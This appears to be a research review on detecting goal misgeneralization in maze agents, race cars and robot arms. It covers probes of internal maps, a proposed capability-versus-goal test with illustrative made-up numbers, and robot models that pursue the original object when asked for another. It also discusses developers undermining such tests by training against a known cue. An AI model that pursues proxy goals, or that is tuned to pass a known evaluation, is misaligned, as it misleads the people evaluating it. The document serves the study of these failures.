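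The model's choices became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and denser. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, which is evidence against a simple preference for one direction or corner. A useless key had more effect. With no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. However, the model made few wrong moves, and some would have gone towards the key by chance. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

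Arghal and colleagues trained a second, small network, called a *probe*, to test what the agent's network encoded about the maze. The probe takes the agent network's internal activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicts whether that square contains the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Its predictions were correct about 70% of the time. It located walls poorly, but its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off, even in 15 × 15 mazes.

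They then calculated the best moves on these decoded maps. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% on average were right on the map decoded at that step. So an agent may head for the right goal but go wrong because its internal map is inaccurate, though an outside observer would see only an unnecessary loss.

The figure is an upper estimate of how many errors come from bad maps. In an open grid, two of the four moves often shorten the route, so some wrong moves would be correct even on an unrelated map. Some of the inaccuracy in the decoded maze may also come from the probe rather than the model. Across all moves, the model's choices fitted the real maze better than the decoded one.

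A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network does, Arghal and colleagues replaced its activations with those from a maze in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing a single layer's activations at the text positions from which the probe's map had been decoded did not affect the agent's moves. Replacing all layers' activations at once affected the moves, but only at certain text positions. Arghal and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and leave open whether the decoded information influences the agent's moves.

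The same caution would apply to a mouse. A probe might find the cheese's position in the network of a mouse that seeks the corner, because a network can encode an object's position without using it to steer towards the object. To show that the mouse uses the information, an experimenter would have to change the encoded position and see the mouse change course.

### Whether there is anything to measure

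All these methods assume that "the agent's goal" refers to something definite. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, so it depends on the model as much as on the system.

One of their arguments is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, any food or anything yellow, and it may want the food now or later. Such distinctions are endless, and the observer decides which to include. This applies to MEG and the agents-and-devices comparison, since both start from a list or class of goals, and it applies equally to proxy returns. In Maze II, for example, some agents that seemed to seek yellow things turned out to follow one colour channel.

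Rajcic and Søgaard also give cases in which the maze leaves nothing to measure. If there is no cheese, or the mouse ends up in the same place whatever it does, random wandering is as good as any other strategy. MEG gives a score of 0 when an agent's choices can't affect the goal, but they point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score. They accept that the capability-conditioned measure of Everitt and colleagues might avoid such cases. Another objection is that the calculations become intractable when several agents influence one another. This limits MEG, but it doesn't matter for a single mouse.

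Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking inside the network because different networks can implement the same goal in entirely different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the other studies, which read activations instead of weights. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its list of weights a great deal without changing what it computes. Rajcic and Søgaard also note that the failure may be due to the type of classifier.

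MacDermott and colleagues can accept much of the philosophical point. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. A score for predictive usefulness doesn't require a goal to exist as a separate thing inside the network. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

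The comparative claims in maze experiments are also more modest than the claim that the objection disputes. Two observers can check, for example, whether the corner predicts the mouse's path better than the cheese does on a given set of levels. For a finer distinction, such as whether the mouse seeks cheese or yellow objects, either an experimenter could build a level where the two goals lead to different behaviour, or the distinction makes no difference to behaviour. The objection is still right that the result holds only for the goals that were compared.

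Arghal and colleagues describe a more technical limit, which Bellot and colleagues proved in 2025. One can infer only so much about an agent's goals from its behaviour when its internal model of the world differs from the real environment, or when the agent moves to situations outside the observed distribution. The second condition affects every method based on behaviour, including proxy returns. A mouse that seeks the cheese on all the test levels may still do something else on an untested kind of level.

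The part about internal models matters most for methods that compare the agent's moves with the best moves in the real environment, such as MEG and the agents-and-devices comparison. If the agent eats apples because it misjudges how often they are correct, these methods would count its behavior as evidence for an apple goal. Giving the agent a view of the whole maze leaves less room for such errors, but the blurred maps in GPT-OSS-20B show that it doesn't remove them.

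An experimenter can compare the agent's moves with the map that a probe decodes from its network, as Arghal and colleagues did, but the result is then only as reliable as the probe. It is simpler to choose levels where a moderately wrong map wouldn't change the best move. If the cheese is ten squares to the left in an open row and the corner is far to the right, a cheese-seeking agent whose map is off by two squares will still move left first.

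## A test that scores capability and goal separately

When a level has the cheese to the left and the corner to the right, the mouse's choice shows its goal only if it could have reached either one. Experimenters have rarely measured both capability and goal on the same level. Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures on training levels and goal failures on shifted ones, and the averages that Abdel Sadek and colleagues report don't show which outcomes occurred together.

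The protocol proposed here combines parts of their experiments so that every maze measures both capability and goal robustness. It is not a published method, and the numbers in its worked example are made up.

### Planting a cue before training

The test starts before training, because the designer has to know of at least one proxy to look for it. The designer adds a *cue* that usually accompanies the rewarded object but earns no reward itself. The dish task of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is a good example to follow, with the dish as the cue. In that task, the mouse has to learn to reach any square, and each attempt ends when the mouse reaches its first item.

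The cheese and the dish should be apart on a small share $\alpha$ of the training levels. Otherwise the intended goal is ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues had this problem with the agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They call its behaviour misgeneralization if the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems, but nothing in its training showed which goal was intended. A few training levels with the cheese and the dish apart remove the ambiguity, because the reward on them depends only on the cheese. Agents trained with $\alpha=0$ are still a useful baseline, since they show which item the network favours without any evidence about the intended goal.

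In UED, the teacher influences how many separated levels the agent trains on. The experimenter should log this number but not control it, because the test partly measures whether the teacher finds such levels. The experimenter should also record whether the teacher's edits can move the cheese without the dish. Agents trained with domain randomization on the same source provide the comparison.

The protocol therefore tests a training method rather than a finished agent. An agent from the standard maze suite has never seen a dish, so its reaction to one would reveal little about the goal it learned.

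The test can't detect proxies that nobody planted, and adding more mazes doesn't help. The experimenter can reduce the problem by searching the training levels for other features that nearly always coincide with the reward, such as a colour, a region or the end of a corridor. For each feature, the experimenter can then build a set of levels that separate it from the reward.

### Four versions of each maze

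For each held-out maze, the experimenter fixes the walls and the starting square, then picks two other squares, $p$ and $q$. The agent attempts four versions:

| Version | At $p$ | At $q$ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together at $p$ | Cheese and dish | Nothing | Whether the agent can reach $p$ |
| Together at $q$ | Nothing | Cheese and dish | Whether the agent can reach $q$ |
| Apart | Cheese | Dish | Which item it chooses |
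| Swapped | Dish | Cheese | Whether the choice follows the item or the place |

A shortest-path program can compute the distance from the start to each item's square. The two distances should be nearly equal, say within two steps, so that a mouse that goes to the nearer item doesn't appear to have a preference. Neither square should lie on a shortest route to the other. In narrow corridors, both items should be in side niches, because a mouse can't walk past a dish that fills the corridor and ends the attempt.

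The experimenter records whether the agent reaches the cheese, the dish or neither. The capability score is the share of mazes in which the agent reaches both squares when the items are together:

$$\text{capability}=\frac{N_{\text{both}}}{N_{\text{mazes}}}$$

Only those mazes count towards the goal score, which is the share of decided attempts that end at the cheese:

$$\text{object share}=\frac{N_{\text{cheese}}}{N_{\text{cheese}}+N_{\text{dish}}}$$

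Like the capability-conditioned measure of Everitt and colleagues, this test evaluates the agent only against what it can do. If a mouse can reach $p$ but not $q$, its choice of $p$ is no evidence about its goal.

### A worked example

Suppose two agents attempt 200 mazes. The choices below come from the version with the cheese at $p$ and the dish at $q$.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes in which it reaches both places | 160 | 90 |
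| Of those, takes the cheese | 40 | 84 |
| Takes the dish | 112 | 2 |
| Takes neither | 8 | 4 |
| **Capability** | 160/200 = 80% | 90/200 = 45% |
| **Object share** | 40/152 = 26% | 84/86 = 98% |

Agent A navigates well but usually goes to the dish. Agent B often gets lost, but when it can reach both places, it nearly always goes to the cheese.

A single solve rate would hide this. Suppose for simplicity that neither agent reaches anything in its remaining mazes. On levels with the items together, A solves 80% and B solves 45%, so A looks like the better agent. On the separated levels, A solves 40 of 200 mazes, or 20%, and B solves 42%. On a benchmark with nine ordinary levels for every separated one, A would score 74% and B 45%, and A's preference for the dish would lower its score by only a few points.

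A benchmark made up entirely of separated levels wouldn't explain the failures either. An agent C that reaches both places in only 42 mazes and takes the cheese in 40 of them would have the same 20% solve rate as A. But C would need more practice at navigation, while A needs more training on levels where the dish and the cheese are apart.

The two object shares come from different sets of mazes, and B's 90 mazes may be easier than the rest. At least 50 mazes are in both sets (160 + 90 − 200 = 50), so the experimenter should also compare the agents on the mazes they share. The "neither" row is another check. Agent A takes neither item in 5% of the mazes where it had reached both places. If that figure were 40%, separating the items would be disrupting the agent's behaviour, and the capability score would no longer describe these levels.

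The swapped version shows whether A follows the dish or a place. Suppose that in 100 of its 160 mazes A takes the dish in both versions, in 28 it takes the cheese in both, and in 20 it goes to the same square in both. In the other 12, it takes neither item in at least one version. A then follows the dish in most mazes, and only 20 suggest a preference for a place.

### Chance, view and repetition

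The swap also sets the chance level at 50%. If a mouse goes to $p$ with probability $x$ regardless of which object is there, it takes the cheese with probability $x$ in one version and $1-x$ in the other. These average to one half, so a preference for one square can't change the combined object share.

Accidental contacts need their own baseline, and the invisible-coin method provides a good one. The experimenter hides both items from the network and counts how often the agent still steps on $p$ or $q$ within the time limit. The closer this rate is to the rate with the items visible, the less the agent's choices reveal about its goal. Path length also helps distinguish deliberate contacts from accidental ones. An agent that takes 14 steps on a 12-step route was probably heading for the item, while one that takes 110 steps may have wandered into it.

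An agent with a small field of view may come across the dish before it sees the cheese. The experimenter can place the items so that both come into view at the same fork, or count only attempts in which both were visible before the agent chose. If the policy is stochastic, each version needs several attempts, and the attempts used to qualify a maze should be separate from those used to measure the choice.

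The 95% intervals for the object shares, using Wilson's formula for proportions, are about 20% to 34% for A and 92% to 99% for B. They cover only sampling error on the mazes for these two trained networks. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing just the random seed could reverse a preference. An average of 26% across ten agents could mean that each takes the cheese about a quarter of the time, or that a few usually take the cheese and most usually take the dish.

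A claim about a training method therefore needs a confidence interval computed across training runs. If the object share varied between runs with a standard deviation of 30 points, five runs would give a 95% interval of roughly 37 points either side of the average. Twenty runs would reduce this to about 14 points. Plotting each run separately is also useful, since an average doesn't show how much the runs differ.

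Even a precise object share depends on how conspicuous the cue is, as the dish experiments showed. A planted cue may be easier or harder to learn than the ones designers overlook. Repeating the test with several cue strengths and values of $\alpha$ shows whether one training method beats another across the range, but not how likely it is that an agent trained elsewhere has picked up a natural proxy.

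### When the cue is a place

If the cue is a place, such as the top left corner, the experimenter can put the cheese there but can't move the corner to $q$, so there is no "together at $q$" version. A mouse that nearly always found cheese in the corner may never have learned to travel anywhere else.

Keeping the cheese in the corner and starting the mouse from many squares, including $q$, gives a partial control. In a maze with exactly one route between any two squares, the routes to the corner from the usual start and from $q$ together cover every square on the route between the start and $q$. A mouse that completes both has therefore travelled every corridor it would need to get from the usual start to $q$, although it has travelled part of the way in the opposite direction. The control is weaker in mazes of scattered blocks, where many routes are possible.

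Changing where the mouse starts while keeping the walls the same would also help explain the blind spots that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found by moving the cheese. If a mouse fails to reach cheese at a square but can travel from that square to the corner, difficult corridors are a less likely explanation for the failure.

This still doesn't show that the mouse can go to $q$ on purpose. A stronger control is to give a copy of the agent a little extra training with the cheese in other places, then test whether the copy reaches $q$. This follows Shah and colleagues' provisional criterion for whether an agent is capable of the intended goal. The experimenter should fix the amount of extra training in advance, because almost any agent would pass with enough of it.

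### Forks on tracks and rival destinations on terrain

An ordinary race track is a loop with no choice of route, so the track version of the test needs forks. Only one branch of each fork gives reward, and the branches rejoin later. In training, striped kerbs (the object) mark the rewarded branch, which usually also has blue tiles (the cue).

The two branches should be mirror images. The experimenter puts the kerbs and the blue tiles together on the left branch, then together on the right, then on opposite branches, and finally swaps them. For each run, the experimenter records which branch the car is on when it reaches a fixed line beyond the fork, or "neither" if it stops or leaves the road first. The layout with both on the right is important because cars that always start out counterclockwise may have had more practice at left-hand bends. The strip that displays the return should be hidden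 in both training and testing, or the car could use it to tell which branch gives reward.

The fork gives a car that follows the wrong cue a branch to drive along. Recolouring the tiles of a standard track wouldn't separate capability from goal, because a car that left a blue road might have been following the usual grey, or its network might no longer detect the road.

The two-legged walker needs a second destination so that the test can show which one it pursues. It could start in the middle of a course, with its network receiving the direction and distance of a beacon and a flag. In training, the walker is rewarded for progress towards the beacon, and the flag usually stands beside it. In the test, the ground on the left mirrors the ground on the right. The walker attempts the course with both markers at the left end, both at the right end, and one at each end in both arrangements. A walker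 that has learned to move only to the right would fail with both markers on the left, so its choices when the markers are at opposite ends wouldn't count. Falls and standing still should be separate entries under "neither", because a walker that avoids moving may have kept its balance well.

### Changing the task on a fixed level

If an agent receives its goal as an input, the experimenter can change the goal without changing the level. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) made this possible for UED in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* with ATLAS, a method whose teacher chooses pairs of tasks and levels. Each task, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", is a *reward machine*, a small diagram that specifies which events move the task to its next stage and when the reward comes. The agent's network processes the diagram along with a view of 5 × 5 squares.

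Suppose a level contains a ball and a square at similar distances. The agent attempts it once with the task of reaching the ball and once with the task of reaching the square. If it reaches the right object each time, it has both skills and its behaviour depends on the task. If it goes to the ball both times, either something in the level determines its choice or it can't reach the square. A third attempt with the ball removed helps distinguish these explanations.

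Both tasks have to be solvable on the same level, which random sampling rarely achieves. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues sampled tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. When they limited tasks to objects present in the level, 83.4% were. Domain randomization solved almost nothing with independent sampling but matched the regret-based methods with the limited tasks. It therefore failed at first mostly because it had too few solvable problems to train on, which a solve rate alone would not have shown.

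The main measure is still the solve rate, averaged over ten attempts per problem and five training runs. Some of the 150 hand-designed problems would suit a more detailed record of what the agent did. In one, the agent has to face a square other than the one behind a locked blue door, because unlocking that door makes the task impossible. The solve rate counts an agent that unlocks the door the same as one that fails by wandering elsewhere, although the first has made a specific wrong choice and the second may be lost.

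Training on pairs of tasks and levels could also create a proxy. If the teacher often pairs one kind of level with one kind of task, the agent can infer the task from the level and has less need to use the diagram. This is especially likely in one version of ATLAS, which starts from single rooms with one object and one-step tasks. Mutations later add objects and stages, which should weaken the link between level and task. Swapping tasks on fixed levels would show whether any of that link remains.

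### Replacing the target in robot benchmarks

Robotics researchers already run a similar test. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Most of the robots in these tests learn from recorded demonstrations instead of a curriculum of levels, but the same ambiguity arises if a scene always comes with the same instruction, because a robot can then succeed without using the instruction.

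*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the instruction to request a different object in the same scene. Success fell nearly to zero, and recordings showed robots still carrying out the original task. Asked for butter, for example, one robot picked up the alphabet soup from the original instruction. From the success rate alone, this would look the same as being unable to handle the new object. OpenVLA-OFT, the model with the sharpest fall, had done about as well on this set of tasks with no instruction as with the original one.

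Fei and colleagues also found that success fell sharply when they moved the target object, and they conclude that the models had memorized positions. A robot arm that reached for the old position would support this conclusion, but one that reached for the object and fumbled would not, and the success rate does not distinguish between these failures.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) recorded which object the robot went for separately from whether it finished the task. They tested four models in simulation and two of them on real robots. The last column below is the share of decided attempts that went to the requested object, calculated from their figures.

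| Model | Went for requested object | Went for original object | Completed task with original object | Requested share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% | 13% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% | 1% |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0.5% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% | 2% |
| π0.5, real | 10.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.7, real | 4.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% | 4% |

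The robots were still capable, since they usually completed the original task. The requested objects were visible and within reach, and in the simulated scenes every object had appeared in the training data. This makes inability an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that a robot could pick up a particular object from its position in a particular scene. The matched protocol would test this by making the same object, in the same position, the usual target.

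Some benchmarks don't allow this test. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a protocol that starts from one task's scene and gives the robot another task's instruction. Each scene allows nine such swaps in LIBERO-Goal and five in LIBERO-Object. LIBERO-Spatial allows none because its ten tasks share one goal, so the protocol can't show whether the instruction or the scene determines the robot's target on that benchmark.

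Other diagnostic tests measure different parts of capability without checking whether the agent has the intended goal. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures of navigation agents to perception, memory, planning or decision. It evaluates planning by comparing the agent's planned route with an expert's route to the instructed destination. An agent that skilfully planned a route to the wrong place would score badly, so its wrong goal would look like poor planning. Recording whether the route leads efficiently to some other likely destination would help to tell the two apart.

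### How low a reward has to be

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization partly by low reward in the test, but they don't set a threshold. The object share doesn't need one, because it identifies a preference whatever the reward. Measuring how much a wrong goal matters still requires a reference point. The best possible return isn't a good one, because an agent can fall well short of it and still do more good than no agent.

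Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two reference points. The *baseline value* $V^{\emptyset}$ is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$ is the expected value of a sequence of states unrelated to what the designer wants. (Formally, it is a random sequence that is independent of the reward function and has the shortest possible description as a program.) Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

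$$V\le\eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. Values of $V$ below the baseline are harmful, and $\eta$ measures how much of the existing benefit the agent has undone.

They illustrate this with a 48 × 48 grid in which squares near one point are valuable and squares near another are harmful. Before the agent arrives, people have brought the situation close to the valuable point, and they would keep improving it without the agent. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 9 is beneficial because it exceeds the baseline, even if 10 was possible. An agent that achieves 3.9 has lost half the baseline value, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic.

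In the cheese maze, the baseline is 0, because without a mouse nobody collects any reward. Ignoring discounting, agent A earns 0.20 per maze on the separated levels and agent B earns 0.42. A earns less than B but does no harm. Now suppose that taking the dish gives a reward of −1. A's average becomes (40 − 112)/200 = −0.36 and B's becomes (84 − 2)/200 = 0.41. A, the better navigator, is then worse than having no agent at all, while an agent too unskilled to reach anything would score 0.

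The degree $\eta$ can't be calculated for this maze, because it requires a baseline above the orthogonal value, and an empty maze has no benefit to lose. To study severe failures, an experimenter would need levels that start with something valuable, such as a store of cheese that the agent could spoil on its way to the dish. Marklund and colleagues define performance as an average that the designer expects before deployment, so the threshold applies to a whole test distribution, not to single attempts.

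### Keeping the test out of training

Publishing the test mazes lets other researchers repeat the measurements, but later agents may then be trained on them. Fei and colleagues guarded against this when they built a training set alongside their benchmark, using different textures, distractor objects and noise settings, and camera angles 5° away from the test angles. Mazes are easier to protect, because a program can generate new ones from random seeds that the evaluator keeps private. A UED teacher may still build a near-copy independently, so the evaluator should compare the mazes in the teacher's buffer with the test mazes, including rotated and mirrored copies.

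A developer who knows the cue could undermine the test more than one who knows the mazes. If the developer knows that the cue is a dish, they can add many training levels where the dish is away from the cheese. The agent will then ignore dishes, but it may be just as likely to follow some other cue. To prevent this, the evaluator can choose a cue privately, add it to the training environment and train a new agent from scratch with the developer's method. This is practical for small mazes but much less so for large robot models.

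The evaluator should also keep the easy mazes in the matched test. Even a clumsy agent can reach both places in them, so they provide most of the evidence about that agent's goal. Fei and colleagues removed benchmark tasks that all or most of their models could solve. That helps to rank models by skill, but doing the same here would discard this evidence.
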